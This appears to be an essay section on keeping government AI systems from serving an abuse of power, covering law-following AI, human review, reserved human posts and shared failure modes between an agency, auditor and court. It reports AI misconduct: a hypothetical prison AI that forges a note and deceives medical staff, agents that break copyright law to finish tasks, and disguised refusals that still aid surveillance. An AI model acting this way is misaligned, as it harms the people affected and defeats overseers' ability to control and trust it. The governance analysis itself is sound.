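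With different specifications, the three institutions would also treat the forged fraud report differently. The agency's system might accept it because it came from the responsible ministry. The auditor's system would have to check it against other sources and tell the legislature if it found none. The court's system could rely only on evidence that both sides had seen, so claimants could challenge the forgery.

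Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a model to follow such a document. The model can treat the text as law and do whatever the current version requires, or it can be trained to hold the values the text describes and act on them without consulting it. A legislature could redirect the first kind of model by amending the document, but so could anyone who captured the drafting committee. The second kind should be harder for reformers and rulers alike to change quickly. Anthropic mainly uses the second approach.

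A written rule shows only what a developer intended. Since naming a role in a prompt adds little, a court would need to train its model on its specification and then test the results. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant? (2026)* warns that a response can be worded like a refusal and still give real help with surveillance, which a count of refusals would miss. A developer's rules also may not cover all of its models. Anthropic's constitution covers its main production models but not necessarily every model it uses internally. Carlsmith wants companies to publish any change to their rules quickly so that the public can object, but he accepts that a company might hide a change and that protest might achieve nothing.

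### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Officials sometimes refuse an illegal order because they fear prison or a lawsuit. An AI system has no such fear, so *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require government AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to reject illegal ways of carrying out legal ones.

In one example, a prison warden punishes an American prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which damages his eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it because it is not a legal person. In this example the state is also immune, and the medical staff are not liable because the system deceived them. Nobody compensates the prisoner, so preventing the act matters much more than it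 does with a human warden.

Tests give mixed evidence on whether models would follow the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes a test in which most of eight models refused more than 90% of requests to break the laws of war, but considers this compliance fragile. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance (2026)* found that AI agents tended to prioritize finishing a task over following copyright law. These results are compatible because a request for a war crime is obviously illegal, while an agent that copies a photograph for a brochure may not treat the law as relevant. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, designed a test for less obvious cases, using harmless requests that an agent can carry out lawfully or unlawfully. Cutting benefits after a forged fraud report is another less obvious case.

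The harder problem is who decides what the law allows. A model could rely on its own reading of the law, but an unusual reading could govern thousands of decisions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a government never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a model making such predictions must not consider whether it could bribe a judge or hide evidence. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If government models had to accept these interpretations, a president could make the models treat an abuse as lawful. But a law that let models reject the interpretations might intrude on the president's constitutional powers.

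Law-following could itself become a common cause of failure. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent, a ruler would need to capture only that judge, and an honest judge's mistake could do as much damage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges drawn at random from across the country should hear such cases first. This would make it harder to choose a friendly judge, though it would help less if the ruler had appointed most of the country's judges.

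The institutions could also interpret the law by different methods. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a model should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An auditor's model might apply both tests and flag any decision that fails either. That would produce more false alarms but make it harder for one clever legal argument to get past every institution.

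The workshop report also warns that models might enforce every rule strictly, including rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply to every case. And a ruler who controls the legislature can make an abuse lawful. Pattison and Manuali found that models already tend to uphold unjust rules. A law-following model would be most useful early in an attempt to seize power, while the ruler still has to break the law.

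### Human sign-off

A rule that a person must approve each AI decision is meant to preserve the discretion that officials used to have. European law already relies on it. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, and requires that humans be able to oversee them effectively.

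Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss a system's errors. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to assess, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists reached the right answer 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion only 20% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* cites a similar result for dermatologists.

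Studies of legal decisions show that people follow some of a system's advice but not all of it. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of this research, reports one experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another trial, judges followed a tool's recommendations about 70% of the time. These figures measure the advice's influence, but not whether people rejected the right advice. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but they would have done better if they had accepted all of them.

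Reviewers are better at noticing a system's errors when they have their own information. At a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault once gave staff incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had spoken to the callers and could read the families' records. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of a claim has no separate information to check it against.

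Michigan's experience shows roughly how much human involvement can help in a benefits agency. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Among the cases it later reviewed, the state found that the accusations were wrong in 93% of those the system had decided alone and 44% of those that had also involved staff. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the error rate was terrible even with human help.

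Green studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argued that the policies make harmful systems look safe and let agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

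*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance (2026)* describes how oversight could fail with Avola, a system that advises caseworkers on benefits. Officially the caseworker has the final say, but managers may present the system as neutral, and a caseworker may feel obliged to agree with it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration (2026)* judges whether oversight is real partly by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A low rejection rate is a useful warning sign, but reviewers of a very accurate system should seldom reject anything. An agency could learn more by secretly adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

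Reviewers also can't catch errors that never reach them, as *Beyond accuracy (2026)* emphasises. Suppose a system sends its least certain decisions to reviewers, and these contain 30% of its errors. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch only 18% of all errors. A ruler who controlled the selection could withhold the decisions he cared about, so it would be safer to let the auditor choose a random sample as well.

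*AllotNet (2026)* describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that uses a simpler rule. The system may put people in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. In a benefits agency, this rule would concentrate staff time on the decisions that do the most harm. But the government could cut the number of reviewers until people in opposition districts waited for years.

### Posts kept for people

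A government could reserve a few posts for people and make some actions impossible without their consent, rather than having people approve everything. In November 2024, for example, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI systems should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. Detaining someone, certifying an election and updating the auditor's model could also require human consent.

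This proposal is meant to preserve individual conscience, but its effect depends heavily on whether an order needs every official's approval or just one's. Suppose five officials would each independently refuse an abusive order with probability 0.3. If all five must approve, the order fails with probability 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83. If any one of them can approve it, the order fails only when all five refuse, with probability 0.3^5 ≈ 0.002. The government could end the prosecution of New York's mayor partly because it needed just one willing lawyer.

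Officials in these posts need security against dismissal and their own sources of information. The law must also specify what happens when a post is empty, because a ruler can otherwise remove an official and appoint a temporary replacement. An order to detain people should wait until the post is properly filled, but an audit should continue, because otherwise the ruler could stop it by never appointing anyone.

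Giving one person a veto can also paralyse a government. In Poland–Lithuania, from the middle of the 17th century, any deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel its decisions. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. Like several separate checks, several vetoes also block more lawful orders by mistake than a single one does. They are therefore much better suited to rare actions that are hard to reverse than to routine payments. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask which delays caused by people are essential to liberty, and which ones AI could safely remove.

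### What the agency, its auditor and the court could still share

Even if the three institutions in the opening example bought from different suppliers, they could share other things:

| Shared by all three | How they could fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The same forgery fools each system | Models from different developers |
| Cloud provider | One outage or government order disables every system | Different providers, or the court's own computers |
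| Training data and case files | The systems have the same gaps or read the same false report | Evidence that the auditor and court collect themselves |
| Power to issue updates | One person weakens every system overnight | Separate testing and approval in each institution |

Some remedies conflict. A developer can watch for abuse more easily if its model runs only on cloud computers that it monitors, and OpenAI's agreement with the US military uses this arrangement. A court that moved its model to its own computers would escape pressure on the cloud provider but would lose the developer's monitoring.

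A rough calculation shows why changing suppliers may not be enough. Suppose each institution fails to stop the abuse with probability 0.2 overall, and that the abuse succeeds only if all three fail. Suppose also that a shared base model causes a joint failure with probability 0.05, shared data with probability 0.05, shared control of updates with 0.02 and a shared cloud provider with 0.01, and that these causes are independent of one another. The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison:

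| Arrangement | Probability that the abuse succeeds |
|---|---|
| All four shared | 0.125 |
| Different base models, the rest shared | 0.080 |
| Different base models and separate updates | 0.063 |
| Only data shared | 0.054 |
| Nothing shared | 0.008 |

Keeping human judges on the appeal court would do more than most of these changes. If the agency and the auditor still shared everything, but the judges failed independently with probability 0.2, the abuse would succeed with probability 0.026. That assumes the judges hear from claimants and don't rely on the agency's files. If they read the same forged report and accepted it whenever the models did, the probability would be above 0.05. The court also can't help people who never appeal, so the auditor would have to look for them.

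Independence costs money, because three institutions need separate contracts, computers and engineers. The auditor can limit the cost of checking by having people review only the decisions its model disagrees with. Suppose the agency decides a million claims a year and the auditor's model disagrees with 5% of its decisions. Reviewing these 50,000 claims by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about ten full-time staff. Reviewing all million would take more than 200. The cheaper method misses any claim on which both models make the same mistake, so the auditor should also check a random sample by hand.

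Disputed claims would take longer, and people who can't pay the rent may suffer more from a delay than from an inconsistent rule. The agency could pay them while it investigates and accept that it won't get some of the money back. Different models may also treat people in the same position differently. The appeal court can correct this by publishing rulings that every system must follow, but a mistaken ruling would then affect all three institutions. If the auditor could keep reporting the harm such a ruling causes, even while everyone obeys it, the court would have a reason to reconsider.

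Forethought warns that if rules greatly reduce productivity, they are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. For example, a ruler who wanted to merge the three systems could honestly promise lower costs, faster payments and the same answer for everyone.
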